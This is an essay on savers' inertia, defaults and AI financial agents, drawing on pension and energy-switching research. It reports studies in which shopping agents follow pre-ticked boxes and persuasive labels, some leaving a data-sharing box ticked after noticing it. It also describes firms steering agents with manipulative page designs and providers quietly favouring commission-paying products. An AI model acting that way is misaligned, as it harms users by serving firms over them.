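The computing costs very little. Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, tested agents built on decision models, a new kind of AI that picks from a list of options without writing any text. On average, an agent bought six products from a simulated grocery shop in 5.8 seconds, at a cost of $0.0012. The team estimates that large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, cost 60 to 280 times as much, or roughly 7 to 34 cents for the same shopping trip. Comparing savings accounts is harder than buying groceries, but even at a hundred times the higher figure, about $34, it would cost much less than the saver's £240.

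At these prices, agents could pursue gains too small for a person to bother with. Hedges cites the banking analyst Tom Brown, who imagines an agent moving spare cash between banks for an extra 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points of interest. On £8,000, that is £4 to £8 a year.

Moving a main bank account also means redirecting a salary and a list of bills. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents can do all of this kind of work, which removes any lock-in caused only by the effort of moving. But an agent can't do the work if a bank blocks it, as the largest US banks now do. Mills adds that an independent agent needs access to data, a way to prove whom it acts for, and clear rules on who pays for mistakes.

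### Agents and the ticked box

Firms design their web pages to steer people, and agents now have to use the same pages. Suppose a saver's agent opens a one-year account for her, and the form has a ticked box that renews the account at whatever rate the bank then offers. If the agent leaves the box ticked, it has overcome her inertia about opening an account, but her money will stay there by default when the year ends.

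In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery shop. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, which gave 21,600 choices. Some agents saw the two products presented neutrally, while others saw one product already selected or labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The team varied which product it marked, so an agent that ignored the marking would pick the marked product about half the time.

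The agents ran on a larger and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with step-by-step reasoning off or set to high. In November 2026 Kaltenpoth and colleagues published nearly the same test on three decision models, with 600 runs each. The table shows how often the agents chose the marked product.

| Type of agent | No marking | Product already selected | Customer satisfaction label |
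| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM, reasoning off | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
| LLM, high reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Decision models | 47–49% | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% |

On average, more reasoning weakened the effect of the default but slightly strengthened the effect of the label, though models differed widely. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default no longer had any effect on it. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 99% of the time with high reasoning and 91% without. Halimeh and colleagues found that the larger models accounted for most of the improvement on defaults. They warn that later versions of the models may behave differently.

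The fast, cheap decision models kept the default almost every time. The two studies used slightly different instructions and software, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, we can't assume that an agent costing a tenth of a cent will resist a pre-ticked box.

These shopping tests probably overstate the danger for a saver with a clear goal. The agents had to choose food for a meal with friends without being told what the user liked. With two similar packets of pasta, keeping the default does no harm, and an accurate customer satisfaction label is useful.

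*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines how an agent's choices change when it has more information. The researchers ran 17 models through more than 80,000 trials, mostly choices between two products, and added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of the products. When the products had the same price and rating, such a line made GPT-5 53 percentage points more likely to choose the product. When prices and ratings could differ, the effect fell to 13 points, close to the 10 points the team measured in people. Under that same condition, the effect on Claude Sonnet 4 was 37 points.

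Telling the agent about the user helped a great deal. When the instructions said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, adding an expert endorsement had almost no effect. But the agents treated each preference as all or nothing. If the user was on a tight budget, price overrode nearly everything else. An agent looking for "the best return" might similarly ignore that the saver needs her money next month.

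An agent that accepts defaults can do well if the defaults are good. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight older models play a game in which they chose between baskets of prizes and spent points to see what was inside. In some rounds the game offered a default, always the basket with the most prizes in total. People earned an average of 161 points without a default and 175 with one. GPT-4o Mini went from 143 points, worse than choosing at random, to nearly 180. Three other models had exactly the same average as GPT-4o Mini when there was a default, which suggests that all four accepted it every time and would have accepted a bad one just as readily.

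An AI agent can notice a bad default and still leave it in place. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on websites with manipulative designs, including a pre-ticked box that shared the user's information. Four agents left the box ticked, even though two of them had mentioned it in their reasoning, and one reasoned that it didn't need to do anything because the box was already ticked. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent asked the user first, because their makers had built in a rule to check before sensitive steps.

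Only a third of the people who tried the same task on their own avoided the bad default. The study had just 22 participants, but it suggests that it is fairer to judge agents by whether they do better than a busy person would. An agent could meet that standard, and support the optimist's case, even if it can sometimes be swayed.

However, firms could find agents much easier to steer than people. At $0.0012 a run, a bank could test a page on an agent 10,000 times for $12. Customers differ from one another, but a page that steers one copy of an agent will probably steer most of the others.

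### Why a saver would keep a poor agent

The people with the most to gain may never install an agent. In the survey for the Mills Review, 45% of adults saw no benefit in using AI for everyday money management, and 24% said nothing would persuade them to use it. These people were generally older and had lower incomes. Those who do use AI tend to use it for products where it would do less to end inertia. Among people who had shopped for investments, 34% had used AI to help, compared with 15% for savings accounts and 8% for vehicle insurance.

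People who install an agent still have to judge when to replace it. Suppose a rival agent would earn the saver half a percentage point more on her £8,000. Staying costs her £40 a year, or 77p a week. In the delay model, a person with a β of 0.8 keeps putting off a task if she values the effort at more than four times the weekly loss, or about £3 in this case. If her time is worth £15 an hour to her, she will keep putting off any switch that takes longer than 12 minutes.

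Three things could easily push the job past 12 minutes.

An agent that has worked for someone for years has a record of their preferences and how they make trade-offs. Mills notes that this record can improve the service but also lock people in. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) points out that people who leave have to start again with an agent that has no record of them.

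Copying the old agent's memory to the new one may not solve this. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) cites earlier work in which simply transferring one agent's memory to another made performance worse. The same problem can arise when a provider replaces the model behind an agent, so staying with the same provider doesn't guarantee that the agent will remember well.

Providers also have little reason to make leaving easy. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) presents an economic model in which copying a memory costs nothing, but keeping it accurate takes both the user's corrections and the company's engineering. In the model, the company does best by making the memory hard to move and not drawing attention to it. This keeps users from taking control, and the arrangement sustains itself. Giving people legal ownership of their memory would change little unless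 they could also move it and knew that it mattered.

Chen and colleagues also find a drawback to portability. The more services use a person's stored memory, the more it exposes her, and the less reason she has to keep correcting it. They tested their model only on simulated data, so it describes these incentives but doesn't show how strong they are in practice.

An agent's memory of its user may matter less for savings than for a companion or a personal assistant. A saver's instructions can be short, such as "This is my emergency fund, ask me above £200, no banks I haven't heard of", and a new agent could work out her spending from her bank statements.

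When the saver switches agents, she has to reconnect her accounts and remember to withdraw the old agent's access. Reconnecting could be easier if both agents use the same data supplier. Hedges reports that Plaid already supplies financial data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, so moving between their products might take only a new permission. A link to a bank that has a private deal with one AI company would be harder to replace.

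An agent built into a phone is already there when the owner picks up the phone. Mills cites Apple Pay and Google Pay as examples of how quickly people adopt financial services built into their phones. The search-engine experiment suggests that a choice screen would do little to change that.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* offers some hope, because it argues that agents make it easier to use several services at once. A saver could let a second agent read her accounts and report what it would have done differently. But the paper also counts a private history that can't be exported among the few kinds of lock-in likely to last, and an agent collects that kind of history.

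### What happened to automatic energy switching

British households have already tried delegating their energy switching. From about 2016, several companies offered to move people to cheaper energy deals year after year. Flipper charged £25 a year and searched the market every quarter. It switched customers only if they would save at least £50 (Kubiak, 2017, *Pay upfront energy switching site Flipper enters administration*). Switchcraft was free to customers because energy suppliers paid it a commission. Switchcraft's *We've helped people save millions on their bills* explains that the company emailed customers 14 days before starting a switch and went ahead unless they said no. Switchcraft therefore moved customers who did nothing, whereas an ordinary energy contract would have left them where they were.

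In a survey by the UK consumer group Which?, reported in *Is energy autoswitching right for you?* (2020), 69% of people who had used an automatic energy switching service found it easy, compared with 87% of those who had used a comparison website. Which? thought this might be because the services were new and unfamiliar.

Wholesale gas prices soared in 2021. Which?'s *Energy price rises* (2021) reported in October that 12 suppliers had stopped trading in two months and that the cheapest deals had disappeared. The autoswitching service Flipper also closed, and 18,000 of its customers had been with suppliers that failed, according to Utility Week's *Autoswitching service ceases trading*. Compare the Market, Uswitch and GoCompare had stopped comparing energy deals, so Flipper's members lost their switching service when it was hardest to shop around themselves.

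The episode is weak evidence about how firms would respond to AI agents, because suppliers did not set out to defeat the switching services. It does show that an agent is worth little when there are no better deals to find. Flipper failed even though it earned its money from members' fees.

The episode also shows a danger in choosing by price. An industry expert told Utility Week that a significant portion of the customers whose supplier had gone bust had switched automatically. Deposit insurance would protect the saver's £8,000 if her new bank failed, but it wouldn't protect her from bad service or a frozen account.

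A writer for loveMONEY did replace his switching service. He had used weflip until a rival, Look After My Bills, took it over, and he disliked dealing with the new company. Look After My Bills' *Frequently Asked Questions* shows that weflip's customers got an email with one button to accept the move and another to cancel. He chose a different service, which found him a deal that saved £67 a year, but the supplier collapsed about five months later. The takeover and the email gave him a clear reason to reconsider, which a user wouldn't have if an agent changed how it ranked savings accounts.

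### How banks could respond

Firms could reduce the gain without blocking agents. Suppose a bank pays 1% on half of its savings deposits and 4% on the other half. If agents moved everyone to the better account and the bank kept its total interest bill the same, it could pay everyone only 2.5%. A saver with £8,000 at 1% would gain £120 a year instead of £240, and a careful saver who already had £8,000 at 4% would lose £120 a year.

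Competition could force the bank to pay more than that. Hedges reports that consultants expect agents to cut banks' net interest margin, the gap between what they earn on loans and pay on deposits, by about 20%. Some of that money would go to savers, although Mills warns that banks might charge borrowers more to make up for it. In an encouraging case from Hedges's history of American banking, more than $200bn left banks within five years in the 1970s and early 1980s for a Merrill Lynch account that paid market rates. A 1982 law then let banks offer market rates too, so savers no longer had to leave to get them.

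His history also gives reason for caution about optimistic forecasts. By 1999, commentators were predicting that internet-only banks would dominate deposits within ten years. The web made it much easier to compare and open accounts, but the challengers he names did not survive as independent banks.

Mills expects firms to compete for customers with retention offers, loyalty schemes and bundles. A bank might offer a cheaper mortgage to people who keep their savings with it, which makes the savings account harder to compare on its own. If agents choose mainly on price, firms might also cut the quality of whatever the agents can't easily measure.

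### Who controls the screen

Firms could also pay to reach the agent. Mills describes five places where people might encounter a financial agent, each with a different owner and a different way competition could fail.

| Where the agent is | Who controls it | Main concern for competition | Who might be liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone's operating system | Phone platform | Platform acts as gatekeeper | Mainly the financial firm |
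| General AI app | AI company | Platform acts as gatekeeper | Financial firm, and the AI company for its part as go-between |
| Bank's app | Bank | Bank keeps customers inside its own products | Bank |
| Comparison service | Comparison company | Access to data and other systems | Comparison company for the choice, financial firm for the product |
| Agent the customer picks | Customer, through permissions she sets | Access to data and other systems | Customer for the choice, financial firm for the product |

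An agent that a customer picks herself fits the optimistic argument best, because it could search widely and work only for her. But it also depends most on other firms' cooperation, and she might have to bear the loss if it chose badly. An agent from her bank would have easy access to her accounts, and liability would be clearer, but the bank would have little reason to let it move her savings elsewhere.

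An agent can also search less of the market than it seems to. Some insurers and comparison sites already have apps inside ChatGPT, and each connection depends on a deal. Mills warns that an agent's answer may cover only the firms connected to it, or favour those that paid for a better place. A chat answer may name one bank without mentioning the others, whereas a comparison website can at least show a list of firms. Mills prefers open standards, which would let any qualifying agent or firm connect on similar terms, but notes that they may develop slowly and firms have strong commercial reasons to keep control.

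Some businesses already worry about losing that control. Hedges reports that the hotel chain Wyndham built an app inside ChatGPT and couldn't get basic figures on how customers used it. Little Caesars, a pizza chain, deliberately kept purchases off the platform. He concludes from such cases that the agent "does not work for the consumer". The cases show that platforms can take data and customers from other firms, but not that they act against their own users, since a platform could withhold Wyndham's figures and still find its users the best room.

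### One choice in place of many

Suppose the saver has six neglected contracts, each costing her £60 a year more than it should, or £360 in total. An agent that recovers three-quarters of this saves her £270 a year. If she never checks on it and it gets worse until it recovers only a quarter, she is still £90 a year better off than without it. The optimists are right that neglecting one decent agent is usually better than neglecting six contracts. She may also find time to review the agent once a year, which she would never do for six contracts.

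But the agent could now get all six contracts wrong for the same reason, such as favouring firms that pay commission. Before, a poor insurer did not make her bank any worse. She could even end up worse off than with no agent if it ran up exit fees or locked away money she needed. Millions of people may also use the same agent, and some of the firms and experts Mills consulted feared that banks would become more fragile if agents could move savings between them instantly.

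Handing over the contracts also removes some useful prompts. Car insurance and fixed energy deals expire, and the renewal letter gives people a reason to compare providers. Once the agent deals with the letters, the saver has fewer occasions to think about her contracts, and the agent has no renewal date to prompt her to reconsider it. Her inertia has moved from the six contracts to the agent. A yearly question about her settings would serve as a renewal date for the agent, especially if it came with a button to transfer those settings to a rival.

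## Whether a default leaves people better off

If inertia keeps most people with an agent, its provider can't treat a low number of cancellations as proof that they are better off. In the company pension plan that Madrian and Shea studied, for example, most new employees kept a default combination of contribution rate and fund that hardly anyone had picked when employees had to choose for themselves.

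### A hundred savers over one year

Suppose an employer has 100 workers. Half do best saving 4% of their pay, and half do best saving 10%. Each percentage point away from the right rate costs a worker $40 a year. Workers dislike the hassle of opting out as much as losing $250, which is about what Choukhmane estimates.

The employer sets the default at 7%. Everyone is three points away from the rate that suits them and loses $120 over the year, which isn't enough to make anyone change it. So all 100 keep the default, and together they lose $12,000.

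Moving the default doesn't reduce the total loss. At 4%, half the workers lose nothing and the other half lose $240 each, which is still less than $250. The total is again $12,000, as it is for every default from 4% to 10%, because any change within that range helps one half of the workers exactly as much as it hurts the other.

The employer could instead require everyone to choose. If they all choose well, nobody saves at the wrong rate, but everyone has to make the effort. If only $50 of the $250 is real effort and the rest is dread or procrastination, required choice costs $5,000. If the whole $250 is real effort, required choice costs $25,000, more than twice as much as the default.

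An AI agent could choose a rate for each worker. If it chooses correctly for 90 of the 100 workers and is off by six percentage points for the other ten, the loss is only $2,400. But the agent might also cost each worker $30 a year without anyone noticing, for example by favouring products that pay its provider a commission. That would add $3,000, bringing the total loss to $5,400. The added $3,000 is a shortfall, the gap between what an agent delivers and what an equally capable agent working only for the user would deliver.

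| Arrangement | Loss to the 100 workers over a year |
| --- | --- |
| One default, anywhere from 4% to 10% | $12,000 |
| Required choice, if $50 of the effort is real | $5,000 |
| Required choice, if all $250 is real | $25,000 |
| Agent that misplaces ten people | $2,400 |
| The same agent with an unnoticed cost of $30 each | $5,400 |

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the ranking. With no hidden cost, the agent does better than the $5,000 version of required choice as long as it misplaces no more than 20 people. If it misplaces ten, it still does better only if the hidden cost stays below $26 each. People make the effort of choosing once but lose money to a bad default every year, so after two years the default has cost $24,000, almost as much as the most expensive version of required choice.

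The $40 figure is probably too high for a real pension, since many workers who save too little in one year make up for it later. It may be about right for an agent's mistakes, because a saver can't later earn the interest they missed.

### Counting the people who opt out

In 2003 Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that companies choose the default that the fewest people reject. Bernheim and colleagues describe the justification for this rule as "ex post validation", meaning that people who don't opt out of a default have, in a sense, approved it afterwards. The rule is easy to use because an employer can try a few defaults, count the opt-outs and keep the default with the fewest, without knowing anything about anyone's finances.

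The rule works only if people who are badly served by a default leave it. None of the 100 workers leaves, so the rule can't tell a default of 4% apart from one of 7% or 10%.

If opting out felt like losing $200 instead of $250, the rule would pick a bad default. With a 7% default, everyone would still stay and the group would still lose $12,000. With a 4% default, the fifty people who need 10% would each opt out to avoid losing $240. Opting out would cost them $10,000 in total if the full $200 per person were real, and $2,500 if only $50 per person were. Either total is less than the $12,000 lost at 7%, so the group would be better off with the default that half of them reject.

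In *Optimal Default Options*, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020) work out when the rule gives the right answer. They study the case where the cost of opting out becomes small, then use simulations to check that the results roughly hold for larger costs. Their main result is easiest to follow when people's best rates are spread evenly around the default and each person's loss from staying at the default grows with the square of the distance between it and their best rate.

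The people who keep the default then range from those it suits perfectly to those whose loss is almost large enough to make them leave. If the loss grows with the square of the distance between the default and a person's best option, the average loss among those who stay is a third of the largest. If people also judge the effort of switching correctly, the largest loss equals that effort. Those who stay therefore avoid the whole effort and lose, on average, a third of its value, so it is good when more people stay.

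When people exaggerate the effort, some of them stay despite larger losses. If the effort is really worth c, and β is the real effort as a share of what it feels like, the average gain from each person who stays is:

c × (1 − 1/(3β))

If $50 of real effort feels like $100, β (the ratio of real to felt effort) is 0.5, and the average person who stays with the default gains about $17. If the same effort feels like $250, β is 0.2, and the average person who stays loses about $33. The average gain becomes a loss when β falls below one third. The best default is the one that the fewest people reject when β is above one third, and the one that the most people reject when β is below it.

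Bernheim and Mueller Gastell get a different answer when many people share exactly the same best rate, as often happens where an employer stops matching contributions. Those people lose nothing under a default at that rate, so the rule of fewest opt-outs works even if people greatly exaggerate the effort of opting out. But their proof is for small opt-out costs. The 100 workers in the example are bunched at two rates, and the rule would choose a default within half a point of 4% or 10% if opting out felt like a $20 cost, but it fails at $200, as the example shows.

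### Waiting for a better week

Opt-out counts don't show how long people stay in a bad default before opting out. The model in Carroll and colleagues' paper on active choice measures how much workers lose through that delay. It assumes that each worker knows her best contribution rate and knows that she tends to procrastinate. The effort of opting out varies from week to week. The employer knows how widely the best rates vary across workers, but not which rate is best for each worker.

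Waiting can be sensible in this model, because a quieter week may come along. A worker's total expected loss is:

average effort in the weeks when she would act + weekly loss × average number of weeks she waits

Suppose the effort of choosing varies from week to week and is equally likely to cost her anything from $20 to $80, while the default costs her $5 a week. If she has no present bias, she acts in the first week when the effort is below about $44. She waits a week or two on average and loses about $40 in total, including the effort. Requiring her to choose on the first day would cost her $50 on average, leaving her slightly worse off.

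Now suppose she has a strong present bias, so that anything later than today counts for only 40% as much (a β of 0.4). She acts only when the effort is below about $27, so she waits nearly eight weeks and loses about $62. In this case, requiring her to choose immediately would save her about $12.

Carroll and colleagues find that the best policy depends on how much people procrastinate and how much their best rates differ:

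- If they procrastinate little and need similar rates, the best default is in the middle.
- If they procrastinate little but need very different rates, the best default is towards one end. The people it suits can take their time, while those far from it leave quickly.
- If they procrastinate a lot, the employer should require a choice, even if their best rates differ only a little.

An off-centre default is surprising because it is designed to make some people opt out. Ordinary opt-in pensions have such a default, since 0% is at one end of the range of contribution rates. The model therefore gives some support to the opt-in design that automatic enrolment was meant to replace.

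The model also assumes that people choose well once they act. Carroll and colleagues recognise that this assumption favours required choice, and think a default is better where the employer knows more than the workers.

Bernheim and colleagues object to the model's standard for what is good for people, which counts a person's long-term plans as her true preferences and her reluctance in the moment as a bias. When she plans ahead, she may underestimate how unpleasant a task will be, and she may judge it better when she has to do it. They also point out that present bias is only one explanation of why people keep defaults.

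An employer could also make people act without removing the default. An earlier version of the paper by Bernheim and Mueller Gastell considers charging people who keep the default and sharing the money among all the workers. In the example, a $15 charge would be enough with a default of 4%. Keeping the default would then cost the half who need 10% a total of $255, so they would opt out, and the loss would fall from $12,000 to $2,500 if only $50 of the effort were real. But if the decision takes hard thought, people may avoid the charge by changing the setting slightly without thinking. The charge would also fall on anyone who never noticed it.

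### How much of the effort is real

The 100 workers act as if opting out cost $250 each, whatever the reason, so their behaviour can't show whether required choice costs them $5,000 or $25,000 in total. This is an example of normative ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which of a person's conflicting choices shows what is good for them.

*Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) builds its test around this $250, which it calls an "as-if" cost. It writes π for the share of that cost that really makes people worse off. π is 1 if a worker correctly judges the effort and decides to avoid it, 0 if she forgot that she could choose, and somewhere in between if she overestimates the effort.

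A worker whose best rate is three points from the default would gain $120 by moving, but she stays because she acts as if moving would cost her $250. Her true gain from moving is $120 − π × $250, where π is the share of the $250 that is a real cost to her. She would be $70 better off moving if π is 0.2, and $130 worse off if π is 1. For the whole group, required choice is better than the default when π is below 0.48.

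Goldin and Reck prove that, under very general conditions, requiring a choice is the best available policy when π is low enough and the worst when π is high enough. In the second case, it imposes a real burden on everyone that many of them would sensibly have avoided. Picking the best policy therefore requires taking a view on π.

They then apply the test to the records of an American employer that matched half of what workers paid in, up to 6% of pay. Required choice was better only if π was below 0.08, far less than the 0.48 in the example. The main reason is that a default of 6%, where the match stopped, suited a large number of workers, whereas no single default suits more than half of the 100.

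For a worker on the median salary of $40,000, the threshold was $162 worth of real effort. Goldin and Reck point out that this is more than eight hours' pay for her, and few people would need that long to choose a contribution rate. On this evidence, the employer should probably have required a choice.

Required choice would have been riskier, though. Compared with giving everyone the ideal rate for free, the 6% default cost the median earner between $160 and $200 a year, whatever the value of π, while required choice could have cost her between nothing and $1,760. If every value of π were equally likely, the average loss would be 0.4% of pay with the default and 2.3% with required choice.

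Making people choose looks less risky if opting out costs less than Goldin and Reck assume. Their average as-if cost is $2,028, similar to the early estimates that Choukhmane considers far too high. If the average were $250, making people choose would cost the average worker at most $250, provided she chose well.

Goldin and Reck also consider the possibility that people choose badly. In their model, if workers who choose for themselves save about 7% less than they should, required choice is no longer the best policy, even when none of the effort is real. Researchers disagree about how many people save too little. Goldin and Reck cite estimates that put the share who save the right amount anywhere from under 50% to over 80%. Beshears and colleagues report a 2001 survey at a large American employer in which 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon,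 but only 3% did so. The employees may have failed to do what they wanted, or they may have answered with what they thought they ought to want.

Bernheim and colleagues are more cautious about conflicting choices. They count one option as better for someone only if she would choose it over the other however the decision was presented, and they leave out choices she didn't understand. Where her choices conflict, they report a range of possible gains or losses instead of a single figure. They then estimate the best default under several explanations of why people stay with it.

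When people stay with a default because of procrastination or inattention, the best default is fairly stable and is usually the highest contribution rate the employer matches. If the match is generous, a default of zero can cost workers 2% of their pay or more. Without a match, much less is at stake. Choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of does little damage even when another default would be better. Goldin and Reck confirm that π hardly affects the best default as long as requiring people to choose is not one of the options considered.

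The answer changes if defaults work by anchoring, which means drawing people towards a number by making it seem normal. Their choices are then poor evidence of what they want, so Bernheim and colleagues judge the results by what people would choose with no anchor. They find that the default barely affects workers' welfare and, since higher contributions cost employers and taxpayers money, that the best default is zero. Researchers disagree about how much anchoring matters in pensions. Bernheim and colleagues think their data favour it, while Goldin and Reck reply that the anchoring model fits better partly because it has an extra number to adjust. Choukhmane's evidence from plans that raised their defaults also points away from anchoring, but the question is too unsettled to rely on either answer.

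Whether a default leaves people better off depends partly on values, even when researchers agree on the facts. In Choukhmane's model, automatic enrolment improves welfare if the policymaker is paternalistic or cares strongly about redistribution. Someone who thinks workers already save about the right amount and doesn't mind how the gains are shared would have much less reason to support it.

These tests suggest that AI agents should rely on defaults more for some settings than for others. Nearly everyone wants an account with low fees and no hidden penalties, so a default that ranks accounts on those grounds could suit almost all users. Transfer limits are more worth asking about, because people probably need very different ones. One person might use her agent to pay £900 in rent, while another uses it only to move spare change.

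However, Carroll and colleagues assume that whoever sets the default wants what is best for the people who get it. An agent's provider may also want commission. Counting opt-outs won't reveal the $30 shortfall in the example, because people don't opt out over a loss they can't see. If anything, a provider could look better on this measure by hiding its costs well.

### Who stays in a bad default

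A default that is bad on average can be much worse for some groups than for others. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studied a British company whose pension default was wrong for almost everyone. The company enrolled new employees at 12% of pay and added nothing to those contributions, but matched the next 6% pound for pound. Employees who could afford to save more than 12% therefore had a strong reason to do so, while those who couldn't had little reason to save as much as 12%.

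An employee on £20,000 who keeps the default for two years pays in £4,800 and gets nothing from her employer. If she paid 6% in the first year and 18% in the second, she would pay in the same amount and get £1,200 from her employer.

Most employees left the default. Of the 671 in the data, 35% had still not changed their contribution rate by their third month, and 25% had not by their twelfth. In the twelfth month, 31% were contributing 4%, the lowest rate normally allowed, and 10% were contributing exactly 18%, which brought in the full match. Hardly anyone chose 11% or 13%, so those who left the default seem to have had a definite idea of what they wanted.

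The people still at 12% after a year earned about a third less than expected, judging by the pay of colleagues who had chosen other rates. Beshears and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that 12% suited lower earners better. Employees in the lower-paid half who changed their rate moved an average of 6.9 percentage points away from the default, compared with 6.0 points for the higher-paid half. If lower earners' best rates were further from 12%, they should have been more likely to leave it, but 69% of them left, compared with 79% of higher earners.

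Lower-paid employees therefore seem to have faced bigger obstacles to making a decision, such as less financial knowledge or a stronger tendency to put it off. But Beshears and colleagues can't rule out that higher earners had more to gain from changing, because they could more easily afford to save above 12% and get the match. The data also come from one company and include no employees who had to sign up for themselves, so they can't show what difference automatic enrolment made.

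Some economists would defend the 12% default because three-quarters of employees made a choice within a year, and most of them may have known what suited them. Those who stayed at 12% were at least saving more than most of their colleagues. The 12% rate is a real example of the off-centre default in Carroll and colleagues' model. But the model assumes that everyone is equally prone to procrastinate, and at this company the people least able to spare the money seem to have been the slowest to leave the default.

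In the first year, 66% of employees never changed the default investments, though most of them had changed their contribution rate. They may have known roughly how much they could save but not how to invest it, or the default investments may have been good enough. If defaults in AI agents follow the same pattern, a provider would have more freedom in setting the rule for choosing accounts than in setting the transfer limit.

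### Saving and borrowing at the same time

None of the tests so far measures what happens outside the pension. A worker who saves an extra £35 a month has to spend less, draw on other savings or borrow. If she borrows on a credit card, the default can leave her poorer even though her pension has grown.

The best evidence is still the UK research on small employers, in which workers took on about £7 of unsecured debt for every £35 or so that automatic enrolment added to their pensions.

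The extra debt is much smaller than the extra pension savings, but its interest can use up most of their return. If the pension earns 5% a year and the debt costs 20%, an extra £35 in the pension earns £1.75 over the next year, while the extra £7 of debt costs £1.40 in interest. Employer contributions and tax relief can still leave the worker well ahead, but someone who gets little of either could gain almost nothing.

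The average also hides differences between people. If one worker in five borrowed the full £35 and the other four borrowed nothing, the average would still be £7, but that one worker would pay £5.25 a year more in interest than her pension earned. The slight fall in loan defaults suggests that automatic enrolment did not push large numbers of people into serious trouble.

Requiring people to choose can lead to more borrowing too. At the company that made new employees return a form, those employees were more likely to take loans and withdrawals from their pension accounts than colleagues who had to phone to join. Carroll and colleagues find this unsurprising, since people with more in their accounts have more to borrow. They had no data on employees' debts or savings elsewhere.

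An AI agent could do much better than an employer for workers with debt. An employer that sets a default contribution of 5% can't see that one worker owes £3,000 on a credit card at 20%. An agent with access to her bank account can, and could suggest paying off the card before saving anything beyond what her employer matches. An agent that sees only her savings account would make the same mistake as the employer.

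### A different default for each person

The 100 workers lose $12,000 because one default has to serve two groups. Carroll and colleagues consider varying the default by traits such as age, but they doubt that employers could tailor it much, because employers know little of what determines a person's best rate, such as an inheritance or a partner's savings. Employers also worry about the legal risks of treating employees differently. The main exception is target-date funds, which vary the default investments by age.

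A rough guess can still help. If the employer could use workers' ages to assign 75 of the 100 to the right rate, the loss would fall from $12,000 to $6,000. An agent with data on people's debts, spending and family plans might do better.

Sunstein has made a broader case for AI "choice engines", systems that recommend or select options to suit each person. He argues that people often lack information and make mistakes that harm their future selves, and that a good engine could save them money and time. Because people care about different things, he wants them to stay free to reject what it selects. An engine improves on his earlier rule with Thaler because it wouldn't have to find one default for everybody. Sunstein also warns that badly informed or self-interested designers could use an engine to exploit people, and that an AI may have its own biases.

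Another objection is that such an engine would learn what people want from their past behaviour, which defaults have shaped. Suppose a company trains one on data from the 100 workers after a year with the 7% default. All 100 are saving 7%, so the engine learns to recommend 7%. This recommendation loses the workers $12,000 a year, even though the engine predicts their behaviour perfectly.

Economists have the same problem with much larger data sets. Fadlon and Laibson show that if a government uses default savings and state pensions to steer short-sighted, passive households, the economy as a whole can look as though those households had planned well. The data then can't show whether the households would have made good decisions on their own. An engine trained on that data might predict that people need little help, when they had been getting help all along.

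The company could train its engine only on people who rejected the default, but they may differ from those who stayed. In the 12% plan, those who rejected it earned more. The differences also depend on the default. *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?* links pension records to a survey and finds that financial literacy matters most for active saving choices when people have to sign up. When an employer enrols them automatically, present bias is the strongest behavioural predictor. An engine trained to identify who needs help under one system could therefore pick the wrong people under the other.

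Carroll and colleagues mention another method, looking at workers who have had long enough to reach the rate they want. That would remove much of the effect of delay, but not the effect of getting used to a default, as some of Roshan's employees did after six months of saving.

The objection is weaker for decisions that don't depend on people's preferences. If two savings accounts are equally safe and easy to withdraw from, the one that pays more is better, whatever savers did in the past, and an engine can work that out from the terms of the accounts. It does need to know people's preferences to decide how much they should save, how much risk to take or whether to lock money away, and past behaviour is the least reliable guide to preferences for those decisions.

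A provider could get better data by asking a random tenth of new users to choose for themselves, with no answer filled in. Among the 100 workers, ten people would have to choose, at a total cost of $500 if the $50 of effort per person is a real cost. Their answers would show that about half want 4% and half want 10%, which a year of records under the 7% default could not show. New users may still not know what suits them, so the provider should ask the same people again after they have lived with their choice for a while.

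## When a default counts as consent

Suppose a neighbour finds the saver's banking password and moves her £8,000 to an account that pays 4%. She is £240 a year better off, but he had no right to touch her money. An arrangement can benefit someone who never agreed to it. People also agree to things that turn out badly, as the Swedes who picked technology funds in 2000 did.

People use the word "consent" for three different things. A person gives express consent through an act meant to give permission, such as signing a form. She gives tacit consent by staying silent when she knows others will take her silence as a yes. Hypothetical consent is what she would have agreed to if asked.

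Only express and tacit consent give anyone permission. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to political theories based on imagined agreements, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Surgeons do rely on hypothetical consent when a patient is unconscious, but not when they can ask her. An agent's provider can almost always message its user, so this exception rarely applies.

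Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp give the standard account of valid consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). On their account, a person consents when she intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and without anyone else controlling her decision. For an arrangement that may run for years, this means that she has the relevant information, understands it, is free to refuse, and can withdraw later.

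Substantial understanding doesn't have to be complete. The saver should know that the agent can move her money without asking, roughly how much it can move, and who pays its provider, but she doesn't have to know how a language model works.

Faden and Beauchamp also describe a weaker sense of consent, in which a person consents by satisfying an institution's rules. A patient who signs a hospital form without reading it has consented in this sense, though she has authorised very little. The saver did much the same when she pressed "accept" without seeing what the agent would count as "best".

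### Why staying put is not enough

The argument against treating inertia as consent has four steps:

1. To consent to something is to authorise it intentionally.
2. Nobody can intentionally authorise an arrangement she doesn't know about.
3. Some people stay on a default without knowing that they are on it.
4. So staying on a default is not, by itself, consent.

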